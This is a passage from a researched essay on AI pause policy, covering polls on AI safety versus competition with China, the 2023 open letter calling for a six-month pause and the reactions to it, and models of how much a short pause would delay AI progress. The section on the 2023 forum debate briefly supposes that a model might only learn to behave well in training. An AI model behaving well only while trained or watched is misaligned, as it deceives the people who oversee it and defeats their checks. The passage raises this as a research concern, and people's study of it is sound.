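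AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals separately, so they could rate more than one highly. About 8 in 10 considered keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half gave competition with China that rating (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The near-zero correlation in the GovAI experiment suggests that many people don't see the two goals as opposed.

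Other pollsters make respondents choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question makes careful development sound as if it has no downside, since it doesn't mention that the country might lose its lead. In another Fox News poll, only 6 in 10 thought the use of AI was moving too fast, so some voters who favor "careful" development may be content with the current speed.

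Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a fairer test because its question stated the possible downside of stricter rules. In April 2026, a majority of voters still preferred such rules even if China might take the lead. The company had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 registered voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive. Who paid for a poll can also matter. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups that wants protection from AI, commissioned the survey covered in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

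The polls therefore suggest that most Americans want more caution and many would accept some risk to the country's lead to get it. They don't show that most want a pause. None of these questions mentions a halt of six months or any other length, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might prefer safety tests or limits on the pace of development.

Many people also misjudge which country is ahead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was, although the best American models are still ahead. A warning that slowing down would let China win could make speed seem more urgent to people who believe China is already winning, or it could make the lead seem already lost.

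### From a survey answer to a vote

A message that changes people's answers in a survey may have little effect a month later. Participants in the GovAI and FrameWorks experiments answered just after reading, before anyone could argue the other side. In ordinary life, a person who hears that an AI race could cause a war will also hear that China is catching up. But GovAI cited earlier research that found newspaper opinion pieces can change minds for some time, and suggested testing them.

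Even a lasting change in public opinion may not influence legislators. Schiff compared tweets about AI from the public and from members of Congress, week by week, from 2017 to 2019. When the public's tweets increased by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, members of Congress posted about 22 percent more tweets about AI that week. For tweets about international competition, the increase was under 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Members posted only 187 tweets on that topic in three years, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Congress's interest in the race grew anyway, and Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts.

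Legislators also have weak electoral reasons to respond. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Public opinion may not be the main obstacle to AI laws. Most voters in the Change Research polls already wanted stricter rules in 2025, yet Congress has not passed a broad law on frontier models. Messages that persuade a committee chair may therefore matter more than messages that persuade a few more voters.

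## The six-month pause letter of 2023

None of those poll questions described a halt of a set length, but the Future of Life Institute had already proposed one to companies, governments and the public. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

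The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several other nonprofits. More than 1,000 people had signed when the first news reports appeared, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and FLI's count later passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked on social media before FLI was ready to publish it.

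### What the institute asked for

The pause would have applied only to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies could have kept selling and refining their existing models, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it did not want "a pause on AI development in general". The letter's wording did not specify how to measure power. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using compute as a proxy and halting training runs above some threshold, but it didn't propose a number. Outsiders could not simply use GPT-4's training compute as the threshold because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

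The institute wanted the pause to include "all key actors", meaning the few companies able to train such models. It named no companies or countries, and it left unclear whether American companies should still stop if a Chinese one refused.

"At least 6 months" sets a minimum length but no end date. The letter also sets the condition that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. FLI did not explain who would judge this, or whether training could resume after six months if nobody was confident. Taken literally, the proposal was a conditional pause with a minimum length, but almost everyone, including FLI, called it a six-month pause.

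FLI wrote that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not agree quickly. It gave the companies no deadline and did not say which governments should act or what legal powers they would use.

The biggest gap was how to check compliance. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work. A company can train a model in its own data center without outsiders knowing, so governments would have needed to track large collections of chips and learn what they were being used for. FLI listed such tracking among the things governments should develop during the pause, so the pause depended on a system that did not yet exist.

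Six months later, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, offered a partial answer in an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said that large AI data centers use megawatts of power and can be detected from space, and that the few companies making the chips could be required to know who their big buyers are. These measures would help find the chips, but they would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers.

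### The race as a reason to stop

FLI used race framing to explain why companies needed to pause together. The letter describes companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can reliably control, and calls the pause a step back from a "dangerous race" to ever larger models. Companies had been using the same language. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when the company put ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine.

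FLI used race framing to argue for a pause, although people usually use it to argue for speed. In its FAQs, FLI argued that nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. It also believed that the companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This reasoning treats the situation as a trust dilemma. However, a company that believed its rivals were in an out-of-control race had little reason to expect them to stop.

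To show that even OpenAI saw the need for limits, FLI quoted the company's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. "That point is now," FLI added. But the halt FLI wanted went further than the pacing OpenAI had described.

The letter gives no reason for choosing six months. In the FAQs, FLI responds to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months "is not long enough" for that. This explains why the pause should not be longer, but not why six months would be enough. FLI wanted companies to agree on safety protocols and governments to set up regulators, and it conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the letter and the proposed pause would help "channel the political will" for it.

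### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through a questionnaire.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. But the signatories shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and that someone should say so publicly.

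These signatories hoped to reach different audiences. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the pause failed. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the power of a few companies than about human extinction. They all wanted some regulation but disagreed about how strict it should be.

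The sample is small, and the people who answered may differ from the three quarters who did not. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when no company had agreed to stop, which may have made people more willing to say they had never expected a pause. But the letter's most prominent supporters said the same. Musk told a technology conference in June, "I didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023), and Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one.

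If many supporters meant the letter mainly as a warning, it is easier to understand why it didn't address verification. This omission also created a problem for them, because governments and companies had to respond to the letter as written, as critics did.

### Hype and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", is cited in the letter's first footnote. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted attention on harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining power. They proposed making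 companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's description of the race. They argued that the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", because companies had chosen to compete for profit and regulation could change those choices.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They matched each of the letter's future dangers with a present one. Where FLI warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, they worried about people trusting models that make mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Pausing new models would not correct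 errors like these. Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it.

FLI replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, that it had supported laws on these problems, and that work on present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive". The letter calls for outside audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI and ways to identify synthetic media, so saying that it ignores present harms is an exaggeration. But the critics were right that the pause, which received most of the attention, would not have affected any product already in use. Neither side measured whether talk of future dangers draws attention away from present ones.

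The criticism that the letter was hype has weakened since 2023. Gebru and colleagues dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, but by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI was helping to build its own successors. FLI suggested in its FAQs that AGI might come "sooner than many expected", which now looks reasonable, even if the letter overstated what GPT-4 could do.

### Too little time

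Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, first published in TIME, agreed that six months would be better than nothing, but wanted to "shut it all down" with an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that work on AI capabilities was "vastly, vastly ahead" of work on alignment. People normally learn from failed attempts, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. On this view, a laboratory that resumed training after six months would face almost the same danger as before.

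FLI would have to answer that a short pause was a beginning. It had asked for "at least" six months and admitted that the necessary work would take longer. A modest request also attracted more people. James Koppel, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought it was unsafe to develop any model more powerful than GPT-4, but said that the letter aimed to "get as many people on board as possible". Yudkowsky's demand would probably have lost the support of Vardi, who was worried about what he called the "clear and present danger" and would not say whether doomsday was coming.

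The disagreement is about whether a short pause makes a longer one more likely. A first pause could show that companies can stop together and that governments can check on them. But it could also let politicians feel they had dealt with the problem. The 2023 letter provides no evidence either way, since the pause it called for never happened.

### Enforcement and who would gain

Andrew Ng, an early leader in modern machine learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". According to Kahn, Ng argued that it could not realistically work unless governments enforced it, and that governments should not halt emerging technologies they don't understand. FLI had accepted the first point by asking governments to step in. On the second, FLI cited biologists in its FAQs, who halted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and resumed them under safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor thought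 such precedents were a poor guide because knowledge of how to build language models was already widespread and the cost was falling quickly. Their objection is stronger against containing ordinary models than against pausing the most expensive ones, which only a few companies could afford.

Other critics suspected that the pause would help companies that were behind. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that it would freeze OpenAI's technology while competitors, including the employers of some signatories, improved their own. Signatories with an interest in the outcome included Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation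 was a major donor to FLI.

FLI's claim that six months was too short for anyone to catch up partly answers Spinellis. OpenAI's competitors took about a year to match GPT-4, without any pause. A halt would still have narrowed OpenAI's lead somewhat, but self-interest cannot explain why many academics signed. A related objection is that companies would also have used the pause to build up an overhang of chips and better methods. The critics also disagreed about who would benefit, since Narayanan and Kapoor thought exaggerated fears would help leading companies such as OpenAI justify keeping their models secret.

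Tegmark called the problem of competition with China "overhyped" and said technology lobbyists used it to stop regulation. He argued that the Chinese government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government had, because it feared losing control to them. China's rules support his point about strictness, but they don't show that its government would have joined a pause.

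### No laboratory stopped

Six months after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the "arms race" between companies had, if anything, intensified. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) pointed out that Musk launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, four months after signing the letter.

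AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter* reprints an MIT Technology Review interview in which Tegmark defended Musk's decision. Tegmark argued that no company could pause alone and that Musk had to "stay in the game" too. This defense is consistent with the letter, which had asked everyone to stop together, but it would excuse any company that kept going. Musk went further than that by adding another competitor to the race he had warned about.

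In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for the next six months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, notes in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was essentially the only model the letter would have stopped. He guessed that OpenAI was waiting because early tests had disappointed it and training would be very expensive. OpenAI never said that it was complying with the letter. A company can therefore appear to be pausing when it is only between large training runs, and in this case the public had only Altman's word to rely on.

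### How much the letter changed the agenda

Supporters make a better case for the letter's effect on politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing that the public was worried. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* also judges that the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and that its organizers might be winning a longer fight to slow AI down. By then, the British government was preparing the AI safety summit at Bletchley.

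Much of this might have happened without the letter. ChatGPT had reached the public in November 2022, and GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter. Hurst (2023) noted that the letter appeared during a surge of public interest in AI that could write and make images. Many of its readers had just used the technology. Even with polls taken before and after the letter, it would be hard to separate its effect from that of GPT-4, because the two came out so close together.

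Some of the government action was also under way before the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. China published draft rules on generative AI about two weeks after the letter, too soon for the letter to be a likely cause. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Altman and Demis Hassabis (Goudarzi, 2023), signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Politicians who acted that summer or autumn may have been responding to this statement, the letter, lobbying from companies or ChatGPT.

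A few signs of the letter's influence are more direct. FLI says in its FAQs that UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, used the letter to urge countries to make faster progress on AI ethics. A pause also came up in the Senate hearings, though Senator Blumenthal dismissed it. Tegmark offers a plausible explanation for a wider effect. He says many researchers and executives were privately anxious but feared ridicule, and that speaking up became safer once hundreds of respected experts had signed. The May statement fits this account, but its signatories could have had other reasons for signing.

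The letter therefore probably sped up a debate that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have started without it. It was less successful at directing that debate. The May statement doesn't ask anyone to stop, and the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments instead of a halt. Tegmark cited a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause", but the poll doesn't show how many of them had heard of the letter or wanted a six-month pause.

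### How organizers and signatories judged it later

Six months later, most of the signatories who commented were pleased with the attention but disappointed with the results. Bengio thought the public alarm was "the correct reaction". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, found the response "mindblowing". Marcus gave the letter some credit for the new interest in AI policy but complained that no new laws had passed. He also mildly regretted signing, because people had misread the letter as calling for a ban on all AI research and accused him of hype.

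Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Any general pause would have applied to Hoffman's company, so he was not neutral. But credibility with developers matters for a proposal that asked companies to act first.

The organizers had also begun to ask for something different. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI, and hoped that Congress would pass a law in 2024. Tegmark wanted a regulator like the one that approves new medicines in the United States. Companies would have to show that a system was safe before proceeding, and if that took longer, "they need to wait a little longer", which would amount to a conditional pause.

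Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on the first anniversary that the letter had sparked a global debate and "represented" a concern that was already widespread and growing. That description leaves more room for other causes of the debate than the claim that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) started it. In its newsletter, FLI (2024) celebrated a year of "unprecedented momentum", citing the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act, which regulates AI without pausing the training of frontier models.

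FLI's next major appeal, in 2025, had no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the count has since passed 134,000, over four times the number on the 2023 letter. In a February 2026 interview reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell, who had helped with the 2023 letter, was still warning about the competition between companies, which he said could risk human extinction.

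## Whether a fixed-duration pause slows AI progress

No company paused in 2023, so nobody has measured how much a six-month pause would slow AI. The lasting delay would probably be shorter than six months, because most other AI work could continue during a pause on large training runs. That work would build up an overhang, a stock of chips, methods and data that companies can't fully use during the pause but can use at once when it ends.

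### What continues during a pause

Chipmakers would keep producing chips during a pause. Belrose (2023) points out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay against pausing, that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, hardware improves 16-fold in ten years but only about 15 percent in six months. Over a short period, the growing number of chips companies buy matters far more. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a frontier company's compute doubles every six months. The overhang from a short pause would therefore consist mostly of extra chips, not better ones. Its size would depend on whether companies kept buying, and they would have good reason to if they expected to resume on a known date.

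Researchers would also keep finding methods that get more out of each chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over six months, that is a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. If a pause banned training runs above a fixed amount of compute, companies could by its end legally train models that would have required more than that amount at the start, unless regulators kept lowering the limit.

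It is less clear how many new methods researchers could find with small experiments alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow this work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, finds that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so companies without large runs might make slower progress. But a six-month pause is short enough that companies could save promising ideas and test them at full scale afterward.

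Data would also accumulate, as customers kept using existing models and companies paid experts to write new training problems. Existing models could improve without retraining. Belrose notes that language models do better when they can produce many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper computing makes this more practical.

A pause would not stop anyone outside the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original gap because followers learn from leaders. Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would give Chinese companies less advanced methods to steal and weaker models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's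 real advantage over China is its greater compute, which a short pause in research would not remove.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a pause lasts *T* months, and a share *k* of the progress that would normally have happened in that time is stored up and released at the end. The lasting delay is

(1 − *k*)*T*,

and the stored progress, worth *kT* months, arrives in one step.

After a six-month pause with *k* = 0.5, AI jumps forward by three months' worth of progress and then stays three months behind where it would have been without the pause. If *k* = 0, nothing is stored, so there is no jump and the full six-month delay remains. If *k* = 1, six months of progress arrive at once and the pause causes no lasting delay. A higher *k* is bad for supporters of a pause because it shortens the delay and makes the jump larger.

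Writers on pauses seldom give a number for *k*, but their assumptions imply one. Belrose expects improved hardware to become available for training as soon as a pause ends, which implies a high *k*. Gan's equations allow an actual calculation. They cover the period, 18 months at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Since compute doubles every six months, it doubles research speed every 12 months, on top of any gain from better models. If a company stops research in month *z* for *T* months, it reaches the final milestone in month *t*, where

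2^(*t*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(*z*/12) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1).

For a six-month pause at the start, *t* is 20.4. The final milestone arrives 2.4 months late, so *k* is about 0.6. For a 12-month pause, the delay is 5.2 months. These figures include only compute growth, and any methods researchers discovered during the pause would shorten the delay further.

In Gan's model, the company also catches up more gradually than the simple formula implies. Its next model arrives a full six months late, and the company then makes up time because it has more chips than it would have had at the same stage without the pause. A short pause can therefore delay the next generation of models by its full length but much more advanced AI by less than half that.

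The effect of a pause also depends on what companies may do afterward. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles over the six months, so it could then follow its original path with a quarter of its compute instead of half. If a rule held it to that share, every milestone would arrive exactly six months late, and *k* would be 0. But the rule would keep limiting the company's speed after the pause.

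Slowing the growth of compute would also keep *k* low, because there would be fewer chips to store. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grew half as fast, AI's ability to do long tasks would also grow half as fast. Its model assumes that finding better methods requires compute for experiments, which rules out runaway progress from software alone.

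In principle, *k* could exceed 1, which would mean the pause had brought advanced AI closer. Belrose expects governments outside a pause to promote AI investment in the hope of leaping ahead. For *k* to exceed 1, they would have to add more progress than the pause prevented, which seems unlikely in six months if the countries that pause have most of the world's AI compute.

### How much progress six months contains

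A fixed-duration pause stops more progress when AI is advancing quickly. The most widely used measure of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

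If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* months. In six months, it would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.8 at the rate estimated in early 2025, and about 3.2 at the newer rate. The table combines these rates with the formula for delay.

| Share of progress stored (*k*) | Lasting delay from a six-month pause | Jump in task length at the end, at the early 2025 rate | Jump at the November 2026 rate |
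|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | None | None |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | None | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

If half the progress is stored during a pause, the jump after a six-month pause today would be as large as the progress made in six months at the older rate. A pause of about three months would now hold back as many doublings as a six-month pause did at that rate.

These factors describe a narrow kind of ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. A model with a time horizon of ten hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a person ten hours, and it fails half the time even on METR's tasks of that length.

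AI models have improved less at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers.

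The gap between AI performance on tests and in ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only enormous errors in that step would close the gap.

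The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

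Even an accurate doubling time doesn't show how hard each doubling is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The change from 1.8 to 3.2 is good evidence that six months now contains more progress on tasks with checkable answers, but it doesn't show how much danger a six-month pause would postpone.

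### The 2023 forum debate

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, hosted a week-long debate about pausing AI. The participants took the risks of AI seriously but disagreed about whether a pause would reduce them. Belrose's essay was one of the main contributions arguing against a pause.

Belrose worries most about sudden jumps in capability. If each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and correct its faults, and use well-tested systems to help supervise the next one. A jump removes much of that opportunity, and Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast, discontinuous progress. Governments could lift a pause gradually, but Belrose doubts they would manage this well once ending the pause had become a political fight.

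This argument is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. Belrose's examples are pauses of ten and twenty years, over which better hardware alone would increase computing power per dollar 16-fold and 256-fold. After a six-month pause, the jump would depend on how many extra chips companies had bought and how well their small experiments had gone.

In Gan's model, catching up quickly after a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one version, a company pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing about safety. The probability of catastrophe still falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later passes through the more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends it running an AI model that is already dangerous. The result also depends on the assumption that developing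 new models twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If the danger rises more steeply with speed, as Belrose's argument implies, catching up could add more risk than the pause removed.

Belrose also expects work to move to less careful developers. The researchers who care least about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Legal companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Progress elsewhere would put pressure on governments to end the pause early.

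Supporters answered that a pause should cover more than one country. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) agreed with David Manheim that the world needed to pause large training runs through an agreement among many countries and international companies. Belrose thought such an agreement unlikely, and feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Whether people relocate also depends on how long they expect the pause to last. Few researchers would change countries to avoid six months of restrictions, and building a large data center usually takes longer than that. Researchers might move if they expected the restrictions to continue.

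That expectation was plausible. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. A believable end date would reduce the incentive to move but also encourage companies to keep buying chips.

The third objection is that alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no system resembling a general intelligence, and Belrose judges that their theoretical work from that time achieved little. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Readers who replied to the essay disputed this, and one argued that nobody could reliably distinguish a model that would behave well in any reasonable setting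 from one that had merely learned to behave well in training. If so, researchers still had plenty to learn from GPT-4, and six months without stronger models would have slowed their work only a little.

Supporters of a pause also argued that a successful first pause could set a precedent for later ones and make investors more cautious. If investors expected more pauses, they might pay for fewer data centers, which would slow progress and leave a smaller overhang. Belrose would reply that the money would go to countries without a pause. Neither side had data on how investors would respond. A single pause with a firm end date gives investors little reason to change long-term plans, so the effect on investment is more plausible if they expect the pause to be repeated or extended.

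### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, some technologies in history should have stopped advancing for a while and then leaped forward. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a search for such cases. It considers a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. The concern is that AI would advance extremely fast or even jump once the ban was completely lifted. AI Impacts answered "No" to the question of whether this had happened with other technologies.

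This makes a large overhang look less inevitable, and so favors a lower *k*. But the evidence is limited, because few technologies have been abandoned while their main ingredients kept improving for other reasons, and then resumed without restrictions. Usually the ingredients improve more slowly too. If airlines stop ordering a type of aircraft, the companies that make its engines have less reason to improve them. AI chips have other uses in science and consumer electronics, as Belrose notes, and during a pause on training, customers would still pay to use existing AI models, which run on these chips. AI could therefore be an exception to the historical pattern.

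### AI that does AI research

The 2023 debate assumed that human researchers would do most of the work during a pause, but by late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of investigation at the company, including interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR chose between these figures.

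Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers' work. Models improve through more compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so that work must speed up by a factor of about four to nine. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten. Anthropic employees informally reported a factor of about 12.

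If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month pause delays what would once have been a year of progress. How much of this is recovered afterward depends on whether AI may keep doing research during the pause. If the pause covers only large training runs, companies can have their existing models develop better methods and use the idle chips for experiments. Six months of research at ten times human speed could produce a very large store of methods, so *k* might be much higher than in 2023. Cotra's reasoning suggests that compute for experiments would limit this, but the pause would free up compute.

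A broader pause could store much less. If all compute had to serve customers, as in the halt that Lifland and colleagues considered, none would be left for AI systems doing research. The models would also stop improving, so they could not help build better successors. When work resumed, the company would have more chips but the same AI researchers. In Gan's calculation, which describes this situation, a six-month pause at the start still yielded only 2.4 months of delay at the end. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

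### When to use a short pause

If governments can pause AI for only a few months, they have to decide when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this from the point of view of people alive today. Delay harms them because they will age and die without the treatments that superintelligence might provide, so Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the paper's assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

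The preference for speed depends heavily on whose interests count. If the welfare of future generations matters too, extinction is a much greater loss, and waiting longer for a small reduction in risk is easier to justify. Bostrom wrote on the forum LessWrong that *Optimal timing for superintelligence* adopts the viewpoint of existing people without arguing that it is the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

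The case for a late pause does not depend on Bostrom's case for speed. Researchers may learn more during a late pause because the models they can study then more closely resemble the dangerous one. A late pause also leaves companies less time to catch up afterward. In Gan's formula, a six-month pause delays the final milestone by 4.4 months if it begins in month 12, compared with 2.4 months if it begins at the start.

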